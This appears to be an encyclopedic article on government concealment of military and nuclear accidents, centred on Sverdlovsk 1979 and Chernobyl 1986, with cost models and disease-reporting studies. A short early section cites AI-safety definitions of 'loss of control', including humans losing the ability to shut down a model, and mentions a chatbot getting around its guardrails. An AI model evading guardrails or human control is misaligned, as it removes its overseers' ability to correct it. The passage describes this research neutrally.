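# State concealment of accidents involving dangerous military technology

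## What counts as hiding an accident, and from whom

Governments that lose control of a dangerous technology often hide the fact for days or even decades. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people, according to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001). Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no leader in Moscow publicly gave the real cause until 1992. When a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the government took less than three days to admit an accident, in a television statement that lasted 14 seconds, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. Several differences may explain the gap. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl was detected in Sweden, while the anthrax fell on a city that Moscow could close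 to foreign investigators. The Sverdlovsk facility also belonged to a weapons programme that the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to run, whereas Chernobyl generated electricity. The country also had a new leader by 1986. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, and the size of the gap depends partly on what counts as an admission.

### Loss of control and concealment

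Loss of control means that a dangerous system or substance does something harmful or risky that the state holding it did not order and cannot promptly stop. An officer's order to strike the wrong building is a mistake but not a loss of control, because the weapon did what he ordered. A near miss is an error that someone stops before it causes harm, such as a false launch warning that a duty officer catches in time.

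Specialists use the phrase "loss of control" in several other ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that defence documents apply it to an enemy's seizure of a weapon, to stolen information and to mishaps in air combat. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear field it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source.

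Some AI researchers define loss of control more strictly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two definitions. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term only to AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The report's stricter definition would exclude Sverdlovsk, Chernobyl and nearly every other accident in the historical record, because people eventually stopped the leak or put out the fire.

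Stix and colleagues sort AI cases by how severe they are and how hard they are to contain. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. Concealment is a problem for the two milder grades, because after extinction there would be no one to hide an accident from. Deviation is a very broad category. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), it technically includes a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails, which no one expects a government to announce.

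Concealment here means deliberate silence, denial or false explanation by officials who know that an accident has happened or have good reason to suspect it. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015), which draws on 25 detailed studies of disasters written with Didier Sornette and 20 briefer ones, uses the term more broadly. It includes any case where facts fail to reach the people who need them, even through complexity or miscommunication. Such accidental failures still matter because they often determine how much leaders know when they first speak.

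### Secrecy, ignorance and caution

Armed forces routinely keep secrets about their weapons, but this secrecy becomes concealment when they stay silent about an accident that has endangered people. American spokespeople must normally refuse to confirm or deny the presence of nuclear weapons at any location, even when it is obvious. The Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) requires the officer in charge at the scene to confirm that a weapon is there once it endangers people.

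In practice, officials can blur that distinction without breaking any rule. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009) barred officials from classifying information to conceal administrative error or prevent embarrassment, but allowed them to classify the vulnerabilities of systems that bear on national security. A weapons accident is usually both an embarrassing error and a demonstration of a vulnerability, so an official who wants to keep it quiet will usually have a lawful reason.

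Ignorance is harder to judge from outside. The Soviet Ministry of Energy's first report on Chernobyl told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., that the core was being cooled and that nobody needed to evacuate the city. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) describes the report as a complete misrepresentation of the situation. Two days after the report, the official briefing the leadership could still offer only hypotheses about the cause, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo*. A minister who repeated the first report on the morning of the accident would have been wrong without lying. But Chernov holds that the plant's managers, who supplied the information, lied to Moscow about the state of the reactor. The useful question is therefore which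 officials knew, and when, rather than whether "the Soviet Union" was ignorant. Ignorance also doesn't excuse officials indefinitely, since one who has good reason to suspect an accident can hide it.

Officials have good reason to be cautious about releasing early figures, which are often wrong, because corrections reduce trust. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that Swedish authorities published what they knew about the fallout from Chernobyl, but part of the public was still dissatisfied, partly because the information kept changing and the units of measurement confused people. Outsiders also make mistakes. A declassified American memo recorded that the entire intelligence community thought the Soviet figure of two dead was "preposterous", although it was correct for the first day.

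A cautious government can withhold its explanation of an accident but still announce that one has happened, tell people how to protect themselves and say that it does not yet know the cause. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, proposed something close to this on 28 April. But by then the authorities had evacuated about 40,000 of a city's 45,000 residents, so they cannot have spent the previous two days waiting to learn whether there had been an accident.

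### The audiences

A government must consider at least five audiences: rival states, allies, its own public, the people who operate the same technology elsewhere, and its own leaders. The Politburo discussed several of them in that session. Anatoly Dobrynin, for many years the Soviet ambassador in Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wondered about sending special information to "our friends", because they bought Soviet equipment for their own nuclear stations. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public should come first. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, had already said that the population was calm, but that only a small circle knew.

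A government cannot broadcast a warning to its citizens without foreign embassies hearing it, so it may hide an accident from its own people to keep it from rivals abroad. Through private diplomacy, it can also tell a rival before it tells the public. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, told President George H. W. Bush the truth about Sverdlovsk in February 1992 and decreed pensions for the bereaved families in April. Wampler and Blanton recount that he did not say publicly what he had told Bush until 27 May.

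Operators of the same technology have the most practical use for the truth about an accident, since they may be about to repeat it. After an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, a new rule required staff at plants with RBMK reactors, the type at Chernobyl, to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and elsewhere took this for a rule about spreading power evenly through the core. Although he had an obvious interest in saying so, the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, reached much the same view in its 1992 reassessment of the disaster. It concluded that the operators did not know that having too few rods in the core could make the reactor itself unstable.

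It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. Chernov writes that the reactor's developers concealed minor accidents at some plants from the operators of others. But when specialists at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania identified a flaw in the control rods in 1983, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised design changes, though he never made them.

Subordinates have strong reasons to hide accidents from their own leaders. Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, and he believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. Subordinates also hide problems outside the Soviet state and in fields other than weapons. Chernov describes a conversation with a senior manager at RusHydro, Russia's largest power-generating company. Its headquarters had asked its security service to gather independent reports on more than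 50 hydroelectric stations, because station managers preferred to send reassuring ones. The security service still missed the abnormal vibrations in a turbine that broke loose in 2009 and killed 75 workers.

### Admission lag and truth lag

The admission lag is the time from the accident to the state's first public acknowledgement that something happened. The truth lag is the time from the accident to the state's first substantially accurate account of the cause and the harm. Comparing thirteen years for Sverdlovsk with three days for Chernobyl is therefore lopsided, because the first figure is a truth lag and the second is an admission lag.

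| Accident | Public acknowledgement | Admission lag | Substantially accurate account | Truth lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, April 1979 | By March 1980, as an outbreak from tainted meat | Less than a year | May 1992 | 13 years |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 | Less than 3 days | 1987 at the earliest | More than a year |

On a like-for-like comparison, the Soviet Union still acknowledged Chernobyl far sooner than Sverdlovsk, though the difference is less clear-cut than the headline figures suggest. It partly acknowledged Sverdlovsk quite early. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency Tass admitted the deaths but gave a false cover story, attributing them to a natural outbreak of anthrax. The story was plausible because the disease did occur in the region.

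Chernobyl shows how a prompt admission can lead to a misleading account. Savranskaya records that on 3 July 1986 the head of the investigating commission told the Politburo that RBMK reactors were dangerous by design. In August, Soviet experts explained the accident at an international meeting in Vienna. They conceded some design weaknesses, which the Los Angeles Times reported under the headline *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But they blamed the accident on an unlikely series of rule violations by the staff and left out the flaw in the control rods. When an operator triggered an emergency shutdown, rods that had been fully withdrawn pushed water out of the bottom of the core as they came down, which briefly raised the power there instead of cutting it.

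Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. The IAEA later concluded that the effect may well have been the decisive contribution to the explosion. It also found that no rule at the time prohibited running the reactor for long periods below 700 megawatts of thermal power, which had been called a violation. The IAEA's reassessment does not establish who decided to leave the rods out of the Vienna account, or whether anyone in the delegation objected.

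Dating the end of a truth lag takes some judgement. PBS notes that Yeltsin's admission came without details, and outside scientists supplied much of the proof. Their 1994 study in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility. Parts of a government can also keep denying what its president has admitted. In 1998 a general at the Russian defence ministry still told a newspaper that professionals laughed at the story.

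### Why officials hide accidents

Officials may want to hide weakness from a rival, conceal a banned or embarrassing programme, keep the public's consent, keep an ally's cooperation, or protect their own careers. These motives overlap, and officials seldom write them down, but they imply different behaviour, which may help to tell them apart. A government worried mainly about a rival has good reason to give its own leaders and engineers the full facts. An official worried about his job will start by misleading his superiors. Chernov attributes much of the concealment inside Russian companies to managers who want to look good and fear punishment for mistakes.

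A banned programme gives officials a reason to lie about the cause of an accident even after the world knows about the deaths. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, so telling the truth about the Sverdlovsk outbreak would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. Documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that Soviet leaders were still debating how to cover up the wider programme in the last years of the Cold War, despite American and British protests.

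In the Chernobyl minutes, Gromyko showed concern for public consent when he asked for a statement that would not cause excessive anxiety or panic. This concern also set one part of the state against another. According to *Political Fallout* (2017), the Soviet civil defence organisation urged informing people and moving them out of danger promptly, while the Party and the KGB feared what the accident threatened.

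A state has a reason to hide an accident from an ally that buys its reactors or hosts its weapons, because the ally may reconsider the arrangement. But it also has a reason to disclose the accident, because the ally may be even angrier if it finds out from someone else.

States want to hide weakness from rivals largely to preserve deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the would-be attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Deterrence depends on the rival believing that the weapons will work when their owner gives the order and will do nothing when he does not. A missile that explodes in its silo or a drone that strays across a border gives the rival reason to doubt both. A rival that decides the weapons are unreliable is less deterred, and one that decides they might go off by themselves has a reason to put its own forces on alert or, in a crisis, to strike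 first.

The Department of Defense lists stronger deterrence among its reasons for neither confirming nor denying where nuclear weapons are. This argument for hiding locations extends to accidents only if a rival would learn more from an admission than it would guess from silence, which is not always the case. A rival that detects an unexplained explosion or launch may assume it is an attack, in which case admitting the accident is safer than staying silent, even if it is embarrassing.

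## When hiding an accident pays

Whatever their motive, officials who consider hiding an accident have to guess whether outsiders will find out and what will happen if they do. A simple model can illustrate how those guesses combine, but its units are arbitrary and nobody has measured its quantities for a real weapons accident.

### A cost model

Admitting an accident at once costs the government A, which covers the embarrassment, the foreign protests and the new doubts about its weapons. Hiding it costs H for certain, because people who get no warning come to more harm and foreign specialists cannot help. Hiding also carries a risk. With probability p, the exposure probability, outsiders discover the accident while the discovery still matters. The government then pays A after all, plus a penalty K for having lied. The expected cost of hiding is therefore H + p(A + K), and hiding is cheaper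 than admitting when

H + p(A + K) < A

which rearranges to

p < (A − H) / (A + K)

Suppose that A is 10, K is 5 and H is 1. The threshold is then 9/15, or 0.6, so a government that cares only about these factors will hide the accident even when exposure is somewhat more likely than not.

| Case | A | K | H | Hiding is cheaper when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.60 |
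| Heavier penalty for lying | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Milder reaction to an admission | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| More damage from silence | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.40 |

Raising K to 20 halves the threshold. This means punishing the lie separately from the accident. An ally might suspend cooperation with a government that deceived it, or a court might jail officials who falsified a report. Lowering A to 4 has almost the same effect. This means other states and the public react more mildly to an admission, perhaps because a rival has agreed not to exploit it or because a law protects operators who report promptly. Here, 6 units of leniency do nearly as much as 15 units of extra punishment. The exact ratio depends on invented numbers, but leniency does more per unit because the government always incurs A when it tells the truth and incurs K only if someone catches it lying.

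How much a state loses by admitting an accident depends largely on how others respond. A rival that uses every admission for propaganda gains a little each time, but it also gives the state a reason to keep quiet about the next accident.

Silence also does damage, H, and if H is larger than A, hiding the accident is always worse for officials than admitting it. But H includes only the harm that the deciding officials take into account. People who live downwind of a laboratory may suffer far more than that. If the accident is certain to be exposed, as Dobrynin thought Chernobyl was, officials lose H + A + K by hiding it and only A by admitting it.

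The calculation changes once a government has lied. Suppose that confessing now would do A + K units of damage, and that continued silence does 1 more unit of damage. Silence then does less expected damage than confessing as long as p is below 1 − 1/(A + K). With A at 10 and K at 5, that threshold is about 0.93, and with K at 20 it is about 0.97. A heavy penalty for lying therefore discourages the first lie but encourages officials who have already lied to stick to their story. A lighter penalty for those who correct themselves would reduce this problem, as would a change of leader, since a newcomer can blame the lie on somebody else. That may be partly why the truth about Sverdlovsk came from Yeltsin, the leader of a new state.

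### Why silence is often safe

Outsiders can also learn from silence. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who know more than their customers can't protect themselves by staying silent.

Suppose ten states each hold an inspector's certificate that grades the safety of their missile force from 1 (worst) to 10 (best), and no two have the same grade. A state can publish or withhold its certificate but cannot forge one. The state with a 10 publishes. Observers then know that a silent state has at most a 9, and they expect a 5 on average, so the state with a 9 also looks better if it publishes. The same reasoning applies to the 8, the 7 and so on. In the end, only the state with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, and observers correctly infer its grade from its silence. Economists call this process "unravelling".

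Complete unravelling requires that everyone knows the state holds the information, that the state can prove it, and that proving it has few drawbacks. Accidents usually don't meet the first condition. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed why this matters in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), a paper about company managers and investors. If investors know that a manager sometimes has no news, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with nothing to report. Managers with good enough news still publish it, but the rest stay silent.

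Military accidents are rare, so a state that is silent about them usually has none to report. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a serious accident at a certain base this year at 2 percent, and the state never announces accidents. Its silence leaves the estimate at 2 percent, because the state would have been silent either way. Then one of the rival's sensors picks up a reading that is 50 times as likely after an accident as without one. The odds of an accident rise from 2:98 to 100:98, or a probability of about 50 percent. A second, independent reading of the same strength would raise the probability to about 98 percent.

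A ratio of fifty to one is hard to reach. A sensor that gives a false alarm in 1 percent of accident-free years would have to detect half of all accidents to reach it. With weaker evidence, the rival only suspects an accident, and the state may be able to contain that suspicion with a flat denial.

The result depends on the state's record of disclosing accidents. If it announces nine accidents out of ten, its silence lowers the rival's estimate of the probability of an accident from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, and the same sensor reading then raises it to only about 9 percent. A record of candour therefore makes a rival more likely to believe the government when a false alarm occurs, but it also makes an occasional accident easier to hide.

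A government can keep its silence from revealing anything by staying silent in every case. The American practice of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons works this way. If spokespeople refused to answer only about bases that had the weapons, each refusal would reveal that weapons were there.

### Bargaining with a rival

Part of A comes from what a rival will do with the information. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is that each side has private information, which the other cannot observe directly, and an incentive to misrepresent it. His argument was about war, but it also applies to weapons accidents because they are private information about military strength.

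Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first would win a war 60 percent of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. The first state expects 50 from fighting, so it should refuse any smaller share. The second expects 30, so it should be willing to concede up to 70. Both therefore do better than war if the first state gets between 50 and 70. If an accident reveals that the first state's missiles are faulty and its real chance of winning is 40 percent, the range falls to between 30 and 50 once the second state finds out. Announcing the fault could therefore reduce the first state's share by 20.

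The rival knows that a state would say its missiles work whether or not they do, so it has little reason to believe the claim. Even a government that has had no accident may therefore find that nobody believes its denial, and a rival that misjudges its strength may demand too much in a crisis.

To be believed, a government has to offer evidence that it could not easily fake, such as access to the site, but access can threaten its security. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify this problem as the main impediment to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons programme to show that the state is keeping its promises, but not so much that it endangers the state. Information that one side gathers to check an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security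 Tradeoff in Arms Control*, an account of a seminar by Vaynman.

Accidents create the same difficulty. To prove that an explosion in a silo was an accident, a state might have to show where the silo is, what fuel the missile used and how quickly its crew could have launched it. An enemy planning an attack would want to know all of that. If the fault affects every missile of the same type, the enemy also learns from the explanation how many others may fail.

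Announcing an accident reveals much less than explaining its cause. A government may therefore have little to lose by admitting an accident but still have strong reasons to withhold the explanation, even if it feels no embarrassment. Outsiders who want a quick announcement would do well not to demand the technical file with it.

A state's tolerance for transparency can change with its politics. Vaynman's 2026 book, according to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, links some agreements between adversaries to the uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest.

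### Evidence from disease outbreaks

Weapons accidents are hard to study statistically because the best-hidden ones are never counted. Disease outbreaks give researchers many more cases, and governments face a similar choice about whether to report them. A country that reports an outbreak may receive medical help, but it may also lose trade and tourists. But an infectious disease tends to spread until foreigners see it, so p rises with time, whereas the evidence of an explosion at a remote base diminishes, which presumably makes weapons accidents easier to hide.

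The usual example is the epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease. China reported 300 cases and 5 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun about twelve weeks earlier, on 16 November 2002. The disease spread to 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (2014).

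Fear of how other countries will react is a plausible reason for such delays, and those countries find it hard to dispel that fear. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop 2017) argues that states hide outbreaks because other countries cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once they know. Fearon gives a similar inability to make binding promises as a second cause of war. In the model's terms, all countries might be better off if A were lower, but each is tempted to close its border when it learns of an outbreak.

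A government may report an outbreak late because it is unwilling to disclose it, or because the country is poor and lacks the laboratories to recognise it. Worsnop (2019), in *Concealing Disease*, tried to separate the two explanations using data on how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, delayed reports.

A stronger test would examine whether countries report differently when the consequences of reporting change. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, found two such changes in the history of meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak during the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. The authorities reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common, so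 a government that reported cases might make the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. From 1996, reporting could bring a reward, because an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in a given year. Under the Hajj rule, the share of countries reporting fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once reporting brought vaccine, the trend was about 6 points a year above the earlier one. Measles reporting, which neither policy should have affected, showed no significant change. When the researchers compared meningitis reporting with measles reporting, the rise remained clear, but the fall was smaller and significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence that rewards encourage reporting is therefore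 stronger than the evidence that penalties suppress it.

The fall in reporting was also consistent with Dye's argument, since it came mainly from countries outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Countries outside the belt could stop reporting cases without attracting attention. Those in it had reported about four and a half times as many cases on average, so nobody would have believed them if they had suddenly reported none.

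Other explanations are possible. If vaccinating pilgrims had prevented real outbreaks, reporting should also have fallen sharply in the countries with the most cases, and it did not. WHO standardised its reporting methods at about the same time as the vaccine scheme began, which probably explains part of the later rise. But the rise was larger outside the belt, even though better methods should have helped most inside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues still warn that an observational study like this cannot prove causation.

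An offer of vaccine works in the model like an increase in H, because a country that stays silent gives up the help. Suspicion can have a similar effect. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006), an earlier theoretical paper, examined "preemptive sanctions", which other countries impose because they fear an unconfirmed outbreak. If a silent country is already losing trade because of rumours, it loses less additional trade by admitting the outbreak.

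### Changing the odds of exposure

Raising p should work too, provided that governments notice the change. In 2005, countries agreed to reform the international health rules so that WHO could publish news of an outbreak without the affected country's consent. Before the reform, WHO needed that consent even if its own monitoring had found the outbreak. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) uses this change to test a formal model with three players: a government that knows about an outbreak, an agency that also knows, and foreign countries that decide how much help to send and how far to close their borders.

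In Ge's model, a country with close ties to the foreign powers reports its outbreaks whether or not the agency can speak publicly about them. Those powers have a stake in the country's recovery and would hurt themselves by cutting it off, so it expects plenty of help and few restrictions. An isolated country expects restrictions and little help, so it hides an outbreak if the agency cannot speak. If the agency can speak, hiding the outbreak no longer prevents restrictions, and the country may as well report it.

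Ge tested this on 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, using the number of outbreak notices that WHO published about each country. Ge measured isolation by how far a country's votes in the United Nations General Assembly differed from those of the United States. After the reform, reporting rose more among countries distant from the United States. All eight main estimates point in that direction, although the largest is about seven times the smallest and one is not statistically significant. Countries politically distant from China or Russia showed no such increase, which fits the idea that governments feared the reaction of the United States and its allies in particular.

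Ge's result held after removing the notices that gave no sign of government cooperation. This makes it less likely that WHO simply published more about uncooperative countries whose behavior had not changed. A weakness that is harder to fix is that the reform applied to every country at once, so the study has no unaffected group. It instead compares states that should have felt the reform strongly with states that should have felt it weakly.

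Ge's model also predicts a drawback to the reform. A higher p makes hiding an accident less attractive without improving the outcome of honesty. Isolated countries tell the truth after the reform because they cannot avoid the restrictions, which are harsh, and they get limited help.

Journalists and ordinary communications also affect p. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* found that internet access and a free press were associated with faster reporting of disease outbreaks. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* (2013) compared official WHO reports with ProMED-mail, a service that circulates outbreak news from unofficial sources. The gap in timeliness between the two was associated with civil liberties and human development. The authors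 acknowledged that they might have overstated the role of transparency because they had no data on communications infrastructure. Freer countries tend to have more phones and better internet connections, so neither study establishes exactly how much of the effect comes from press freedom.

### Counting Covid deaths

Every government eventually admitted that Covid-19 was present, so the question during the pandemic was usually how many people had died. Early comparisons of official figures seemed to show autocracies doing better than democracies. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) offers two explanations. Autocracies may have been more efficient because they could impose tough measures, or their figures may have been biased. Most studies favoured the first, but *Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) found that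 the difference disappeared after controlling for how transparent countries were with data.

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, looked for bias more directly by comparing official Covid deaths with excess mortality, which is the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. A government can lower its official Covid figure by defining a Covid death narrowly, but to hide the excess it also has to falsify its total death count or, as Turkey did, stop publishing it.

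Neumayer and Plümper studied 93 countries with reported death totals from March 2020 to December 2021 and found that the gap between the two measures was larger in less democratic countries. They controlled for infection rates, age, vaccination, income, strictness of containment measures and government effectiveness. The most autocratic countries under-reported 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people a month than the most democratic, or about 6,350 more a month in a country of 50 million. In a wider sample of 158 countries, where some totals were statistical predictions, the effect was a little over half as large.

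Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were full, and weak administrations miss deaths unintentionally. The controls may not capture all of this, and Neumayer and Plümper say they cannot prove that any particular government under-reported on purpose. They make an exception for Belarus, whose figures they regard as plainly fabricated. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

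Their explanation fits the cost model well. Autocrats and elected leaders both want to look successful, so admitting a high death toll may damage both about equally. But autocrats can restrict the media and pressure health authorities, which lowers p. They also depend less on the health of the general population, which lowers the H they feel.

An individual official may face a much higher A than the state does. In 2004, China began a programme that set a ceiling on accidental deaths in each province and held back the promotion of officials who exceeded it. This gave officials a reason to underreport deaths as well as to prevent them. In a 2017 paper on these "death ceilings", Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found a sharp break in the number of reported deaths at the ceiling, which suggests that officials manipulated the count.

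### What the model leaves out

The model has a single decision-maker who knows that an accident has happened. Leaders often don't know, because their subordinates keep bad news from them, as at Chernobyl. They may also have avoided finding out. Laxminarayan and Malani treat disease surveillance as a choice. If reporting an outbreak brings only punishment, a government has less reason to pay for the tests that would detect one. The same could apply to a defence ministry that decides not to install another sensor or commission another safety review. Its later denials would be sincere, so they would not count as hiding in the model.

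Some failures to report have nothing to do with incentives. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a study of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic obstacles to passing reports upward, but also too few staff, poor access to diagnostic tests and a lack of time. An outsider who sees only a late report cannot easily tell which of these caused the delay.

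Different parts of a government also stand to lose different amounts. Suppose a weapons ministry would lose 10 from an admission and feels none of the harm from silence. With K at 5, it prefers to hide the accident whenever p is below about 0.67. A health ministry that would lose only 2 from an admission, but would have to deal with 4 units of extra illness if the accident stayed secret, prefers to announce it at once, whatever p is. The government's choice then depends on which ministry controls the announcement.

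Officials may hide an accident out of habit, without considering how likely it is to be exposed. In an organisation that classifies everything by default, nobody has to decide to keep an accident secret, but announcing one requires signatures from several people, each of whom could be blamed for the announcement.

Shame is harder to fit into the model. It can make an official hide a mistake that would have done them little harm to admit, or confess to one that nobody would have found. One could add shame to A in the first case and to H in the second, but a model that can be adjusted after the event to fit any motive predicts nothing. The model is more useful for predicting how behaviour will shift when p, A or K changes, as it did with the meningitis vaccine, than for explaining why a particular person lied.

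## Chernobyl, 1986: how an accident was hidden at each level of government

People inside the Chernobyl power station were the first to understate the accident. When Gorbachev heard about it a few hours later, he was misinformed on the most important point, because he was told that the reactor was intact. Within two days he and his colleagues knew that it was not, and they began to understate the accident to everyone else.

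### How bad news softened on its way up

The explosion destroyed the station's fourth reactor at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, while staff were testing its emergency power supply. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer running the test, maintained that the reactor had survived and that water tanks had blown up. The director, Viktor Bryukhanov, and the chief engineer repeated this claim, according to the Polish historian Dworaczek (2020) in *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej*. They also reported far too little radiation, because their instruments could not register any more. A reading at the top of a meter's scale is only a minimum, but it can be mistaken for the actual level if a report doesn't mention the meter's limit.

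By about 3:30 a.m. the staff had reason to distrust the figures. Zerkalo's fortieth-anniversary chronology, *The Two Realities of Chernobyl* (2026), describes how the only instrument they had found that could measure up to 1,000 roentgens an hour went off the scale and broke. At that rate a person receives a lethal dose in less than half an hour. Higginbotham's *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4* found that the report Bryukhanov signed after 10 a.m. still drastically understated the radiation. Bryukhanov may have believed that the reactor was intact, but if his staff had told him about the broken meter, he had good reason to suspect otherwise.

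Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, wrote in *From the Diary of Vitaly I. Vorotnikov* (1986) that Bryukhanov's report went first to an official in the party's heavy-industry department. The official rang Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary responsible for energy, who told Gorbachev. In this version of the report, the reactor was "apparently" undamaged. The energy ministry's written report omitted that qualification. Its advice against evacuating the city came from the health ministry, which, as Dworaczek points out, was relying on radiation figures from the plant. The two ministries seemed to agree because both were repeating information from Bryukhanov.

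News passed along such a chain can lose most of its seriousness without anyone telling a big lie. If five people pass it on and each makes it sound a fifth less serious than the version he heard, the last listener gets about a third of the original. Real messages don't shrink so evenly, but each official has the same reason to play down the accident, since he may have to explain why it happened while he was in charge. Bryukhanov also had a financial reason, because his pay depended on how much electricity the station produced.

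The false information affected Gorbachev's response. He called a special session of the Politburo but scheduled it for Monday, after the weekend. It is unlikely that he would have waited two days if he had known that the core was burning in the open air.

Officials learned how serious the accident was by inspecting the site themselves. A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, arrived during Saturday, and several of its members flew over the reactor by helicopter. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the army's chemical troops, drove to the station and measured the radiation himself. At about 7 a.m. on Sunday, nearly 30 hours after the explosion, the commission told Moscow how serious the accident was. Even then its members understood only part of the danger. Gorbachev later recalled that they had eaten dinner in a local hotel in ordinary clothes, without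 respirators, when the food, air and water were all contaminated. This suggests that they were not knowingly hiding the danger.

### Thirty-six hours in Pripyat

The station's workers lived with their families in Pripyat, a new city a few kilometres away. No official advised residents to stay inside, and they spent Saturday outdoors in warm weather and celebrated 16 weddings.

Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, visited the area in early May and sent the leadership a secret memo on his findings. It appears in the National Security Archive's *Чернобыльская катастрофа в документах Политбюро ЦК КПСС* (1986), a Russian collection of Politburo papers on the disaster. Gubarev wrote that the radiation situation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but nobody would take responsibility for an evacuation. Instructions that had existed for 25 years left that decision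 to local leaders, who could have got everyone out on foot before the commission arrived.

The commission hesitated too. Some specialists wanted to evacuate at once, while Shcherbina and others feared spreading panic. At 8 p.m. on Saturday the Ukrainian government secretly ordered 1,125 buses to be ready. Shcherbina decided on Sunday morning to use them, and Nikolai Ryzhkov, the Soviet prime minister, approved. City radio announced a "temporary evacuation" at 1:10 p.m., and the buses took away 44,460 people that afternoon. Officials told them they would be gone for three days and did not mention the radiation levels.

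The secret police acted before anyone in Moscow had decided on a policy. On 26 April the Kyiv branch of the KGB reported that it was working to stop leaks and "alarmist" rumours, according to the Ukrainian Institute of National Memory's *O que o governo soviético (não) escondeu sobre Chernobyl*. The next day the KGB cut Pripyat's long-distance telephone lines. At that stage secrecy was the standard response to an accident and did not require an order from a leader who knew the facts.

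Moscow's own silence is much harder to excuse after Sunday afternoon, when Yuri Izrael, who ran the state weather and environment service, told the party leadership that the wind had scattered radioactive material in all directions and that other countries would detect it. Dworaczek judges that the party and the government could not have treated the accident as minor after that. They still said nothing in public for more than a day.

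### The alarm in Sweden

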